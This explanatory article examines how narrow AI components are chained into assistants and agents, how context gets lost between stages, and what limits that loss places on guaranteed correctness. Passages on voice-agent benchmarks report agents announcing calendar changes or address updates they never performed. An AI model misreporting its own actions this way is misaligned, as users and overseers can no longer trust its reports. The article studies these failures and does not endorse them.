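# Can narrow AI systems that lack context be reliably combined into more general services?

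## What does it mean to build a general service from narrow AI systems?

A narrow AI system does one kind of task, such as transcribing speech or ranking documents. A combined service links several narrow systems, usually with ordinary software between them, to handle a wide range of requests. Each model or program in the service is called a component. Voice assistants, customer-service chatbots and the newer "agents" that book travel or edit files mostly work this way. The most ambitious version is Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services, a proposal to reach general ability through a large collection of bounded services. Engineers have been building such combinations for half a century. It is less clear how far people can rely on them, and much of the difficulty is that each component receives little information about the user's situation.

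### One request, several components

Suppose Ana says to her phone, "Move my three o'clock to Thursday and tell the others." A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language-understanding component turns the text into an instruction with an action (move), an object (the event at three) and a new date. A calendar program changes the entry, another program looks up the participants, a third sends them a message, and a speech synthesiser reads out a confirmation.

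An interface is the point where one component hands its output to another. It has a format, such as a date and a time in a fixed order of digits, and a meaning that the engineers of both components have to agree on. "15:00" fits the format whether it means three o'clock in Ana's office or in London, so a calendar program will accept it either way.

Context is the facts about the user, the situation and earlier events that determine which answer or action is right. Ana's sentence leaves out nearly all of it. She may have two entries at three, one in her work calendar and one in her private one. "Thursday" may mean this week or next. "The others" probably means the people who accepted the invitation, perhaps also the person who booked the room, and probably not the colleague who declined. A human secretary would know most of this and ask about the rest. In a combined service, the same facts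 are spread across a calendar, an address book, a mail archive and last week's conversations, and each has to reach the component that needs it.

### Narrow in what sense?

"Narrow" is a matter of degree. A program that converts "next Thursday" into a date is narrow by any measure. A large language model, which engineers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, is very broad in subject matter: the same model can draft a contract, explain a proof and translate a recipe. But it has only what it learned in training and the text that the surrounding software supplies with the request, so it cannot determine which of Ana's colleagues declined the invitation unless that text includes the replies. The calendar program can do very little, but it has a record of who declined.

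This is one reason engineers still combine broad models with other components. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) point out that a model's training data are static, so a service needs search or retrieval to use recent information. Training also exposes the model to the whole training set, so a service that must answer each user only from the files that user may open needs more than a model. They also argue that it is hard to guarantee that a neural network will avoid a given behaviour, but developers can filter its outputs. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but training still cannot supply information that appears after it ends, such as new entries in a user's calendar.

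A component can lack context because it never received a fact it needed. The messaging program receives a list of addresses and a text, and if the list wrongly includes the colleague who declined, the program lacks the information to correct it. A component can also receive the fact and be unable to use it. The calendar entry may contain the note "Priya doesn't work Thursdays", which a calendar program stores as a string of characters and a language model may overlook among two hundred other entries. More information helps when a fact is missing, but it can do harm when the component already has the fact and fails to use it, because irrelevant passages distract language models.

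Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined this distinction precisely for question answering in *Sufficient Context*. The context C accompanying a question Q is sufficient if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the true answer. If Ana's two calendars each show an entry at three and nothing distinguishes the entries, the context is insufficient, however much other text it includes. If there is only one entry and it is out of date, the context is sufficient even though the answer will be wrong, which the definition allows by design.

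To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues used a language model as a rater, which classified 93% of 115 difficult human-labelled cases correctly. They then sorted questions from three standard data sets by whether the context was sufficient and examined the errors in each group. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well when the context was sufficient, but models still gave wrong answers to a non-trivial share of those questions. Better retrieval alone could not have removed these errors. The error rates are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current models.

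### Four ways of combining components

In a fixed pipeline, components run in an order that engineers choose in advance, each working on the output of the one before. Ana's request above goes through a fixed pipeline, and so do questions in most systems for retrieval-augmented generation, where a search component fetches documents and a language model answers from them. Zaharia and colleagues cite a finding from the data company Databricks that 60% of language-model applications used some form of retrieval-augmented generation. Engineers can test a pipeline piece by piece, but it is rigid. If the recogniser outputs "Tuesday" for "Thursday", the calendar program has no recording to check the word against.

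A router sends each request to a specialist component, such as one for calendars, messages or music, so each specialist can stay simple. Some routers select by price instead of subject. FrugalGPT, which Zaharia and colleagues describe, learns from a small set of examples which language models to use for which inputs, and could match the best single service at up to 90% lower cost. Ana's sentence is awkward for a router that selects by subject, because it needs both the calendar component to supply the new time and the messaging component to tell the others.

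Pipelines and simple routers follow rules that a programmer wrote down or a fixed selection step. A language-model orchestrator works out the steps afresh for each request, calls other components as tools and assembles the result. An early and unusually explicit example comes from Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *HuggingGPT*, who used ChatGPT to control specialised models from Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models. It works in four stages:

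- Task planning. The language model turns the request into a list of tasks. Each has a name, an identifier, a list of the earlier tasks it depends on, and arguments.
- Model selection. Software filters the available models by type of task, ranks them by number of downloads and puts the descriptions of the top few into the language model's input. The language model picks one.
- Task execution. The chosen models run, in parallel where no task depends on another. Where one task needs another's output, the plan contains a placeholder, and the software replaces it with the actual result.
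- Response generation. The language model receives the plan and all the results, and produces the reply.

In Ana's case, the plan would make the message depend on the calendar change, so that the message gives the time the calendar program actually saved. Such an orchestrator can handle requests whose sequence of steps no engineer foresaw. But it selects components on little evidence, just a written description and a popularity count. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) lists unreliable dependencies between tasks, execution overhead and the lack of robust error recovery as other weak points of HuggingGPT.

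Tools don't have to be AI models. In early 2024, ChatGPT Plus could call a web browser, an image generator and a program that runs Python code. To use any of these, the language model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The harness, ordinary software around the model, runs the call and puts the result into the model's next input.

In the fourth arrangement, several agents exchange messages. Each agent is typically a language model with its own instructions and tools. Ana's agent might message the agent of her colleague Ben to find out whether Thursday suits him, and Ben's agent would check a calendar that Ana's agent has no permission to open. This protects Ben's privacy but divides the context, since each agent has only its own information and the messages it has received. If Ben's agent replies "Thursday is fine" without adding that he will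 be travelling and can only join by phone, Ana's agent cannot take that into account. Designers can reduce the dependence on messages by giving the agents a common workspace. *ARIADNE* (2026), a system for generating solutions to programming contests, accumulates intermediate hypotheses, constraints and partial results in one structured store that all agents can draw from.

Products mix these arrangements. An orchestrator may call a whole speech pipeline as one of its tools, and a router may send each request to one of several orchestrators.

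### From blackboards to orchestrators

The common workspace predates language models by decades. Hearsay-II, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1970s under a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, interpreted spoken sentences with separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and phrases. These programs, called "knowledge sources", communicated through a shared database, the blackboard. Each became eligible to run when a certain kind of entry appeared there, and then added or changed entries. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues explain in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980) that the entries were hypotheses with credibility ratings, and that rival hypotheses could coexist. If one word could be "tell" or "till" and another "brings" or "rings", all four readings of the phrase remained possible until evidence from another level favoured one. The system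 could therefore recover from an early mistake, which tends to be final in a pipeline. A scheduler chose which eligible program ran next, an approach that *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) connects with problems for which no fixed pipeline can set the useful order of work in advance. Hearsay-II interpreted 90% of its test sentences correctly, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Nii's *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures* (1986) traces how the general model grew out of such systems.

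The assistants that reached a mass public used a simpler design. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. Both relied largely on a speech pipeline and a router that sent requests to specialist programs, which handled the commands engineers had prepared. Orchestrators followed in 2023, once language models could turn a loosely worded request into a plan. By 2024, Zaharia and colleagues were using the name "compound AI system" for any system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components. Some researchers have since returned to the older blackboard design. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) proposes it for groups of language-model agents, on the grounds that blackboards were meant for ill-structured problems and mixed sources of knowledge. The resemblance between agent systems and blackboards can be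 superficial, however. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* accepts the comparison only where contributions modify a common representation of the problem and scheduling depends on that representation, which rules out a chat log open to every agent.

### Right on average, or right every time

Reliability is the share of requests that a service handles correctly under stated conditions. A figure measured on short English commands in a quiet room, with one calendar and one time zone, does not show how reliable the service is for someone on a train who uses two calendars. A request should count as handled correctly only if the whole task is done. If a service moves Ana's meeting but tells nobody, it has handled her request incorrectly, even though most of its components worked.

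*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) scored language models in this all-or-nothing way. It gave eleven models 323 tasks to complete through tool calls in simulated versions of three Tencent products, one of them a meeting planner for a workplace of 995 employees. Each model attempted each task three times from the same starting data, and an attempt counted as a success only if the final state of the database exactly matched the intended one. Kimi-K3, the best performer in the basic setting, succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. It succeeded in all three attempts on 58.8% of the tasks and in at least one on 87.6%, so on about 29% of the tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, given the same request and the same data.

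These tasks involve much more work than Ana's. A task in the meeting planner changes 48.5 database rows on average, and Zheng and colleagues removed tasks that a weak model solved easily, so the percentages don't estimate success on everyday requests. But the gap between average success and success every time does carry over to those requests. Researchers now measure it directly. For instance, *τ-bench* (2024) reports a pass^k score, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

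An average success rate makes a service sound more reliable than daily users will find it. If each request independently has a 90% chance of success, a person who makes one request every working day has about a 12% chance of getting through a month of twenty working days without an error. At 99%, the chance is about 82%.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an average also hides the pattern of failures. Suppose two services each handle 90% of Ana's requests correctly. One fails whenever the meeting is a recurring one, and she soon learns to move those by hand. The other fails on a random tenth of her requests, so she has to check every result, which takes most of the time she hoped to save. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks and found random failures common. Models that could solve a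 task often did not do so consistently, and two years of new releases had brought only small gains in reliability, which they define more broadly to include robustness and the ability to predict failure. They judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable where it acts alone. Ana's service acts alone unless it shows her the change before making it, because the messages will have gone out by the time she notices a wrong date.

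## What happens to a request as it passes through a chained assistant?

A classic voice assistant, such as the early Siri or Alexa, handles a request like Ana's in about seven stages. Each stage converts its input into something smaller and easier for a program to use, and passes on only what fits the output format. Suppose Ana speaks on Tuesday 6 October, and the meeting she wants to move is at three that afternoon.

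### From the wake word to the spoken reply

A small program monitors a continuous stream of sound for the assistant's name and sends a signal to start recording when it detects it. According to *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2019), a security and privacy review, only this step runs on the device, and the commands that follow go to the cloud. This protects Ana's privacy, but if she told Ben a minute ago that Thursday would suit her best, the later stages have no record of it. In a home with several microphones, the assistant must also pick one. *Jaco* (2022), an assistant that runs offline, picks the one that detected the name first.

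The speech recogniser can usually produce several candidate transcripts of the recording, each with a score. *Contextual ASR Error Handling with LLMs Augmentation for Goal-Oriented Conversational AI* (2025) reports that Alexa's recogniser gave the developers of a cooking and home-improvement assistant up to five candidates. A simple pipeline passes on only the candidate with the best score. The text also lacks Ana's tone, her pauses and any sign of whose voice it was.

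Language understanding comes next. An intent is a label for an action that developers have prepared, and slots are the blanks a program needs filled to carry it out. In *Snips Voice Platform* (2018), a request for light becomes the intent SwitchLightOn, with the room as a slot. Large assistants first route the request to a domain, such as recipes or calendars, and then choose an intent and slot values within it. *A Scalable Neural Shortlisting-Reranking Approach for Large-Scale Domain Classification* (2018) calls this order well established.

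An assistant routes each request to a skill, a program that serves one area, and routing gets harder as the number of skills grows. Older assistants had 10 to 20 built-in domains, but *Efficient Large-Scale Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* (2018) gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 skills for assistants open to outside developers. Many of these skills could handle a question about baking an apple pie, so some assistants made users name the skill they wanted. Alexa can also check whether a skill can handle a request before choosing it, and the skill returns YES, NO or MAYBE, according to Amazon's *Request Types Reference*.

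Once the assistant has chosen a skill and an intent, it discards the runners-up, along with any words that fit no slot. Those words can reverse the meaning of a request. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) sorts the failures of mobile voice assistants by stage. One failure it lists under language understanding involves a German speaker who abandoned a request mid-sentence and asked for a joke instead.

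The dialogue state records the current intent, the slots that have values and the values the user has confirmed so far. Alexa summarizes it as STARTED, IN_PROGRESS or COMPLETED. In Amazon's *Dialog Interface Reference*, COMPLETED means that every required slot has a value that passes the developer's checks. If Alexa asks "Shall I move it?" and Ana answers no, the state is still COMPLETED, so Amazon tells developers to check a separate confirmation field before acting.

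The request then goes to the skill. Amazon designed this interface so that software teams could add voice features without waiting for its language experts, as *Just ASK* (2017) recounts. In a shortened version of Amazon's format, with invented names and values, Ana's request looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "IntentRequest",
  "dialogState": "COMPLETED",
  "intent": {
    "name": "MoveEventIntent",
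    "slots": {
      "EventTime": { "value": "three o'clock" },
      "NewDate":   { "value": "thursday" },
      "Notify":    { "value": "the others" }
    }
  }
}
```

The fields that Amazon lists for such a request include no recording, recognition score or alternative transcript. A slot can come with several ranked matches from a list of permitted values, but all of them derive from the same transcript. The complete message does include some context, such as the account, the device and whether music is playing. A skill receives what is on a screen only if engineers have added a field for it.

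The calendar skill changes the entry and returns a sentence, often from a template, for the speech synthesiser to read out. The table shows the whole chain in its simplest form, though real products pass on somewhat more information.

| Stage | Input | Output | What goes no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-word detection | Continuous sound | A signal to start recording | Anything said earlier in the room |
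| Speech recognition | The recording | One line of text | Tone, pauses, the speaker's voice, other transcripts, scores |
| Routing, intent and slots | The text | A skill, an intent, slot values | Runner-up skills and intents, words that fit no slot |
| Dialogue management | New slot values and the state so far | An updated state | Remarks that filled no slot, earlier conversations |
| Fulfilment | The structured request | A result with a few values | Other matching events, clashes, who declined |
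| Wording | The result | A sentence | Any value that the template omits |
| Speech synthesis | The sentence | Sound | Layout, links, anything meant for the eye |

### How one word moves a meeting by a week

Now suppose a door slams while Ana says "Thursday". The recogniser gives "Tuesday" a score of 0.48 and "Thursday" 0.45, and passes on "Tuesday". Tuesday is a valid date, so the slot fills and the dialogue state becomes COMPLETED. The calendar skill, three stages after the recogniser, finds the meeting at three today. Because today is Tuesday, it moves the meeting by a week, to Tuesday 13 October, and messages the participants. The template produces "I've moved your three o'clock and told the others", which is true but omits the new date.

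The calendar skill had evidence of a possible error, since someone moving a Tuesday meeting to the following Tuesday would normally say "next week". The recogniser had a second reading that scored almost as well. Together, these facts justified checking with Ana, but no component had both.

Engineers have long known about this gap, and some have tried to close it. *Revisiting the Boundary between ASR and NLU* (2021) describes a method for Google Home that tries lower-ranked transcripts when the language-understanding component can't parse the best one, then asks the user to confirm. This wouldn't help Ana, because the transcript with "Tuesday" parses. *Slugbot* (2018), a conversational program for Alexa, keeps all the candidate transcripts and asks for clarification when the average recognition score is too low, but one doubtful word in ten may barely lower that average.

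A transcription error can be easier to repair in a narrower setting. The surgical assistant in *Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (2025) often transcribes "CT" as "city", and a later correction stage repairs most of these errors. Surgeons viewing scans have little reason to say "city", so the mistake is easy to spot. If a calendar assistant transcribes "Thursday" as "Tuesday", the mistake is harder to spot because both words are plausible.

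Ana will probably learn of the error from a puzzled colleague, and she will have little idea which component caused it. *Different Types of Voice User Interface Failures* (2020) reports a similar difficulty among users, who couldn't identify the reason in 68.8% of the cases where an assistant had chosen the wrong intent.

### The same request with a language model in the middle

Most newer voice agents keep the recogniser and the synthesiser and put a language model between them. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness in such a pipeline combines operating instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the caller's words as text into one input for the model. The instructions alone had a median length of about 31,000 characters in the 49 phone agents that Mishra and colleagues wrote for their tests.

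The model then picks a tool, writes the arguments, reads the result and either makes another call or replies. If the recogniser has again produced "Tuesday", the exchange with the calendar might run as follows:

```
find_events({"date": "2026-10-06", "start": "15:00"})
  -> {"id": "e41", "title": "Budget review",
      "accepted": 4, "declined": 1}
move_event({"id": "e41", "date": "2026-10-13",
            "notify": "accepted"})
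  -> {"status": "ok", "messages_sent": 4}
```

A tool call resembles an intent with filled slots, and Amazon had already moved toward tool calls. Amazon's *Request and Response Reference for Alexa Conversations* describes a skill receiving a function's name and arguments instead of an intent.

Several of the old losses disappear. The model receives Ana's whole sentence, including words that no developer prepared a slot for, and any earlier turns of the conversation that the harness includes. It can use both the calendar and the messaging program for one request. It also receives the result of the first call before making the second, so it has evidence that the meeting is already on a Tuesday and could ask Ana whether she meant Thursday.

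The model receives a single transcript without the information the recogniser dropped, such as a confidence score, an alternative reading or any indication that a door slammed. Software that detects the end of speech may also mistake a pause for the end and cut a sentence in two, so the model receives half of an account number as if it were a complete message.

Language models also introduce errors of their own, mostly when reporting results back to the user. A language model can announce a calendar change that never happened, which a template can't do if it runs only after the calendar reports success. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) analysed 3,300 calls to 11 voice agents and found at least 27 cases, across 10 of the agents, in which the agent announced an action or a state of affairs that its tool calls didn't support. These cases made up about 2% of the failures reviewed, and the count was deliberately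 conservative.

The reply also has to work as speech. Mishra and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B wrote mostly in Latin letters in 43 of its 60 Hindi conversations, and a Hindi synthesiser can't pronounce Hindi written that way as intended. GPT-5.2 made 2,672 of its 2,765 tool calls without any accompanying text, so a caller would have heard nothing while it worked.

### Where the failures begin

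Researchers can measure how many failures a speech recogniser causes by giving the same language model a perfect transcript and then the recogniser's version. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, did this with 594 spoken requests, each requiring at most one tool call. The model produced the correct action in 489 cases with perfect transcripts, and in 445, 435 and 427 cases with three different recognisers. Recognition errors added a net 44 to 62 failures to the 105 that occurred with perfect transcripts. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small. A stronger one would presumably have failed fewer than 105 times with perfect transcripts, which would make the recogniser's share of the failures larger.

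Changes to a few kinds of word cause most of the harm. Wang and colleagues took 210 of the requests and changed one thing at a time, such as "the" to "a", or "22" to "32" in a request to set the temperature. The table gives the resulting loss in correct actions.

| Altered part of the request | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Negation | 25.7 |
| Number, time or date | 21.9 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 17.1 |
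| Words that select the action | 12.4 |
| Other slot value | 9.5 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Other words outside the task | 1.4 |

The usual measure of a recogniser is the share of words it gets wrong, which counts all these errors equally. The three recognisers looked good by that measure, with 6.3% to 8.1% of words wrong. In almost half of the cases where an edit turned a correct action into a wrong one, the model still chose the right tool but gave it a wrong value, as in Ana's case. The speech was synthetic and in English, so these figures are weak evidence about real callers.

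The same kinds of word also seem to matter in longer calls. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 simulated calls to an airline, a hospital's personnel office and an IT help desk. Among the seven systems that were pipelines, accuracy on names, codes and dates had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. This can't establish that transcription was the cause, because seven is a small number and the pipelines differed in their language models as well as their recognisers. Logs of telecom and retail voice agents in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) show how transcription errors could make a call fail. Callers gave their phone numbers in exactly the requested format, but the system often misrecognised them, and the calls ended in repeated prompts or a transfer to a human.

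Many failures would remain even with better speech recognition. Mishra and colleagues, who work at the voice company Smallest AI, simulated 490 phone calls in text. Only 53 included garbled or split messages, so most errors had to start in the language model. Six of the seven models earned 82% to 89% of the available points for choosing the right tool, 65% to 78% for argument values, and 42% to 73% for reaching the state that the caller wanted. The scores might be higher with step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers switched off wherever they could because a live call leaves little time for it.

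In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested models that process sound directly, with no separate recogniser, on customer-service tasks. Two raters labelled the first critical error in each of 91 failed calls and blamed the simulated caller for 14. Of the other 77, 29 began with faulty reasoning, 26 with misheard speech and 12 with something the agent made up, such as a claim to have updated an address when it had made no tool call. In the remaining 10, the agent stopped responding or ran out of time. These proportions don't carry over to failures in general, because the researchers had picked tasks that text models solved but most voice models failed, and tasks that most voice models solved only in clean audio. Logging the caller in was the worst bottleneck, since nothing else could happen until it succeeded and agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled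 them out.

A failure often becomes visible at a later stage than the one where it began. For example, choosing the wrong tool may lead to wrong arguments. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) therefore traces each failed tool call back to the earliest stage that could explain it.

If much of a request is lost in the transcript, removing that step might help. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Text to Voice*, using 313 customer-service requests that they converted from text to synthetic speech. They gave three models each request as the original text, as audio, and as a transcript from a separate speech recogniser.

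| Model | Original text | Sound | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Scores from sound and from transcripts differ by at most 1.5 points, and sound doesn't always score higher, but these voices were clear. When Bogavelli and colleagues gave the simulated callers a French accent and added café noise, the pipelines' average task completion rate fell by 19 percentage points, while the average for models that work directly on sound stayed within 5 points of its earlier level. So relying on a transcript seems to hurt performance more when the audio is difficult. But direct models can also do worse with difficult audio. In the retail tasks of Ray and colleagues, unfamiliar accents lowered the score of Google's model by 1 point, OpenAI's by 11 and xAI's by 18.

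The largest drop that Laskar and colleagues measured came from vaguer wording. They had other language models rewrite the requests more vaguely, then gave them to the tested models as text. Qwen3-Omni's score fell from 62.2 to 37.6, a loss of 24.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the change from text to sound. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, which still counted only the original tool call as correct, even though a vague enough request no longer contains the information needed to work out what that call was.

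## When does missing context make a correct answer impossible to guarantee?

Suppose Ana's smart speaker announces, "The fan has been running for six hours," and she answers, "Turn it off." A monitoring program made the announcement, but the component that picks the device receives only her words and a list of the devices that are running: the lamp, the fan and the radio. If the announcement had been about the lamp or the radio, this component would have received the same input. It may pick the fan by luck, but no component with this input can be right in all three cases.

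### The condition and its proof

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for such cases and calls it the observation-aliasing impossibility theorem. "Aliasing" here means that different situations look the same. A world x is one complete way things might be, including what Ana meant. Ω(x) is the observation that a component receives in that world, and C(x) is the set of actions that are correct there. A policy π picks one action for each observation, so it is always correct if

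π(Ω(x)) ∈ C(x) for every world x.

Such a policy exists if and only if, for every observation y, the worlds that produce y have at least one correct action in common:

⋂ C(x), taken over all x with Ω(x) = y, is not empty.

To prove this, first suppose a policy is always correct. For any observation y, the policy picks the same action π(y) in every world x that produces y. That action is correct in each of these worlds, so it belongs to all their sets C(x). Conversely, suppose the worlds behind each observation share a correct action. A policy that picks one such action for each observation is then correct in every world.

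In Ana's case the three sets are {lamp off}, {fan off} and {radio off}, which share no action. Had she said "Turn everything off", all three worlds would share a correct action, and the missing announcement would not matter. So an interface can safely drop many details, such as the lamp's brand, as long as it never merges worlds that have no correct action in common. Choosing what to keep is harder. Heng proves that finding the fewest fields a program needs to judge every proposed action is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. A simple search can still find a sufficient set, though it may be larger than necessary.

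The idea is decades old, as Heng acknowledges. Whitehead and Ballard described it in 1991 for agents that learn by trial and error, and Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* lists "incomplete perception", "perceptual aliasing" and "hidden state" as names for the same problem. According to *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011), early researchers either made the agent avoid ambiguous situations or gave it a short-term memory to tell them apart. In distributed computing, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson used a similar argument in 1985 to show that computers exchanging messages cannot always reach agreement if one of them may crash. Heng also credits team decision theory, which studies choices by people who hold different information, and Halpern and Moses's work on common knowledge. Heng adds the condition for choosing a correct action and exact values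 for how well a guess can do.

### How well a guess can do

Suppose k worlds look identical to a component, and no action is correct in more than one of them. The component may choose at random, but it observes the same thing in all k worlds, so it chooses each action with the same probability in all of them. Let pᵢ be the probability that its action is correct in world i. Each action is correct in at most one world, so p₁ + … + pₖ ≤ 1, and the smallest pᵢ is at most 1/k. The component can achieve exactly 1/k in every world by choosing with equal probability among k actions, one correct in each world.

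The best guaranteed success rate for Ana's three devices is therefore 1/3. A component that always turns off the lamp has a guaranteed rate of 0, because it always fails when she means another device.

Random choice does better when the correct actions in different worlds overlap. Suppose a component must book one of three rooms, and exactly one is already taken, but it doesn't know which. No room is free in all three possible worlds, but choosing uniformly at random succeeds with probability 2/3 in each. In general, the highest success probability a component can guarantee across all the worlds is 1/τ\*, where τ\* is the smallest total weight across the actions that gives each world's correct actions a combined weight of at least 1. In the room example, a weight of 1/2 on each room achieves this minimum, so τ\* is 3/2. Accepting nearly optimal actions doesn't remove the problem, because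 certain success still requires one action that is nearly optimal in every world the component can't tell apart.

An extra fact helps if it separates the worlds. A hint of b bits sorts k worlds into at most 2ᵇ groups, so the guaranteed rate is at most 1/⌈k/2ᵇ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the speaker asks "Do you mean the lamp?", Ana's answer supplies one bit. A "no" leaves the fan and the radio, so the guaranteed rate is only 1/2. If the speaker instead asks "The lamp, the fan or the radio?", her answer tells it which one she means. The monitoring program could also make the question unnecessary by passing on the word "fan".

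Asking the user for missing context works only if the question is good and the answer is usable. *LHAW* (2026) let agents question a simulated user about tasks with missing details, and they still did worse than agents given the full description. Poorly phrased questions may be one reason. Their most common fault was combining several questions into one.

### Why later components cannot restore the fact

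Adding a second component to check the first, or running five copies and taking a vote, doesn't raise the guaranteed rate above 1/3 if all of them start from Ana's words and the device list. Heng proves this by induction. In the first round, each component's message depends only on its own observation. In every later round, it depends on that observation and on earlier messages, which depend only on observations. If two worlds give the components the same observations, the whole exchange is the same in both worlds, and so is the final action. Random choices don't change this, because the argument applies to every outcome of the random draws. Longer reasoning doesn't help either, because it is a series of steps computed from one observation.

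Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use information theory to make a related argument. Let Y be the correct answer, S the full context and M a message computed from S. Then

I(Y; S) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is the data processing inequality. It follows that the lowest possible error rate with S is no higher than with M, because a component that has S can compute M and then do whatever a recipient of M would do.

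A component can recover a lost fact by making a new observation. In Ana's earlier request, the calendar entry provided such evidence against the transcript's "Tuesday". A tool call helps if its result differs between the worlds that look alike to the component. Reading the log of announcements would help, but looking up the power consumption of Ana's three devices wouldn't.

The monitoring program in Ana's service recorded the deciding fact, but the component that acts doesn't have it. Engineers can fix this by changing the interface. Agent harnesses lose information in similar ways. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes a harness that shortens a tool's result to fit a length limit before the model reads it. The same system loses a worker's finding if the worker doesn't pass it to the component that writes the final verdict.

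An accurate message can also leave out the deciding fact. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents checking an order. One knows which of two connector types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, so each agent correctly reports a 50% chance of a match whatever it sees, and the two reports can't be used to tell whether the connectors match. In a fuller test that also covered capacity and temperature, combining such probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while sending the agents' specifications to the final model gave 60 out of 60. Two of the three models tested had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their errors came from the message format.

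The sender may not know which fact the recipient needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual of up to 64 entries, and limited delivered messages to 64 tokens (word pieces). The final answer was right in all 100 cases when the second agent learned the code before replying, but in 74 when it had to send entries without knowing the code. A more compact encoding of the manual fitted within the limit and removed the difference.

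### An experiment with one hidden event

Heng tested the theorem in an experiment called Study I. In each task, a language model, gpt-6-sol, reads a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert and reapply changes to one shared setting. The model must name the version that is current at the end. The last event is one of three operations, each of which leaves a different version current. Heng left this event visible in one form of the task and blacked it out in the other. When it is blacked out, the model receives the same text whichever operation took place, so a guess has a one in three chance of being correct.

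| Method | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| Search tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Search tool that can reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

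None of the scores between 12 and 17 is significantly above chance. This is weak evidence for the theorem, which needs a proof, because the tasks guarantee the outcome by design. If the three operations are equally common, no method that uses the same text can average more than one third correct. The model never failed once it had the missing fact, which is more informative because it shows that the model's reasoning was good enough for these tasks. The results for the two search tools also show that a tool helps only if it can supply that fact.

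The preprint's only author, Heng, works at the company Tote AI and proposes a harness as the remedy for such failures. Heng also ran the replication, which used 80 new tasks and two models from another provider. Both models solved all 80 when the text included the current version. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 13 to 21, depending on the method, and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 0 to 6, while chance would give about 27. The hidden event had changed the version in every task, but Haiku gave the earlier version in 76 of them. So although 1/k is the best rate that a policy can guarantee, a model can do much worse.

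### Missing information and weak reasoning

More reasoning can help when a component already has the fact it needs. Chu and Shen gave a Qwen model a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25 correctly.

This also limits what the data processing inequality can show about real components. Tran and Kiela assume that a single model makes full use of its context, but acknowledge that long or noisy contexts can prevent this. Splitting the work among several models may then help each one find the relevant information, although it adds no new facts about the world. *PACE* (2026) points out that the argument also assumes a fixed total amount of reasoning, and that external tools can get around it.

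The theorem's condition is stricter than the sufficient-context test of Joren and colleagues. An out-of-date calendar entry can pass that test, but it fails the theorem's condition if the meeting may have moved since the entry was written, because the entry looks the same whether or not the meeting moved, and the two cases need different actions. Even when each component has enough information, the whole service can still produce a wrong result, because the components can together overspend a shared budget or convert units inconsistently.

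### When guessing is reasonable

The theorem concerns only guaranteed correctness, so a system that lacks context can still guess right most of the time. Suppose that when Ana says "Turn it off" with no other context, she means the lamp in 80% of cases, the radio in 15% and the fan in 5%. A system that always turns off the lamp is right 80% of the time, far more often than one that chooses at random, but it is wrong whenever she means the radio or the fan.

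Language models know a lot about what people usually mean. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on documents that give familiar words special meanings. On one set of invented four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25%, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 70% without the document's definition and 97% with it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), researchers removed the words that identified what each question was about. Among 469 cases in which a model answered both the full and the shortened question, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Correctness did not change in the other 352.

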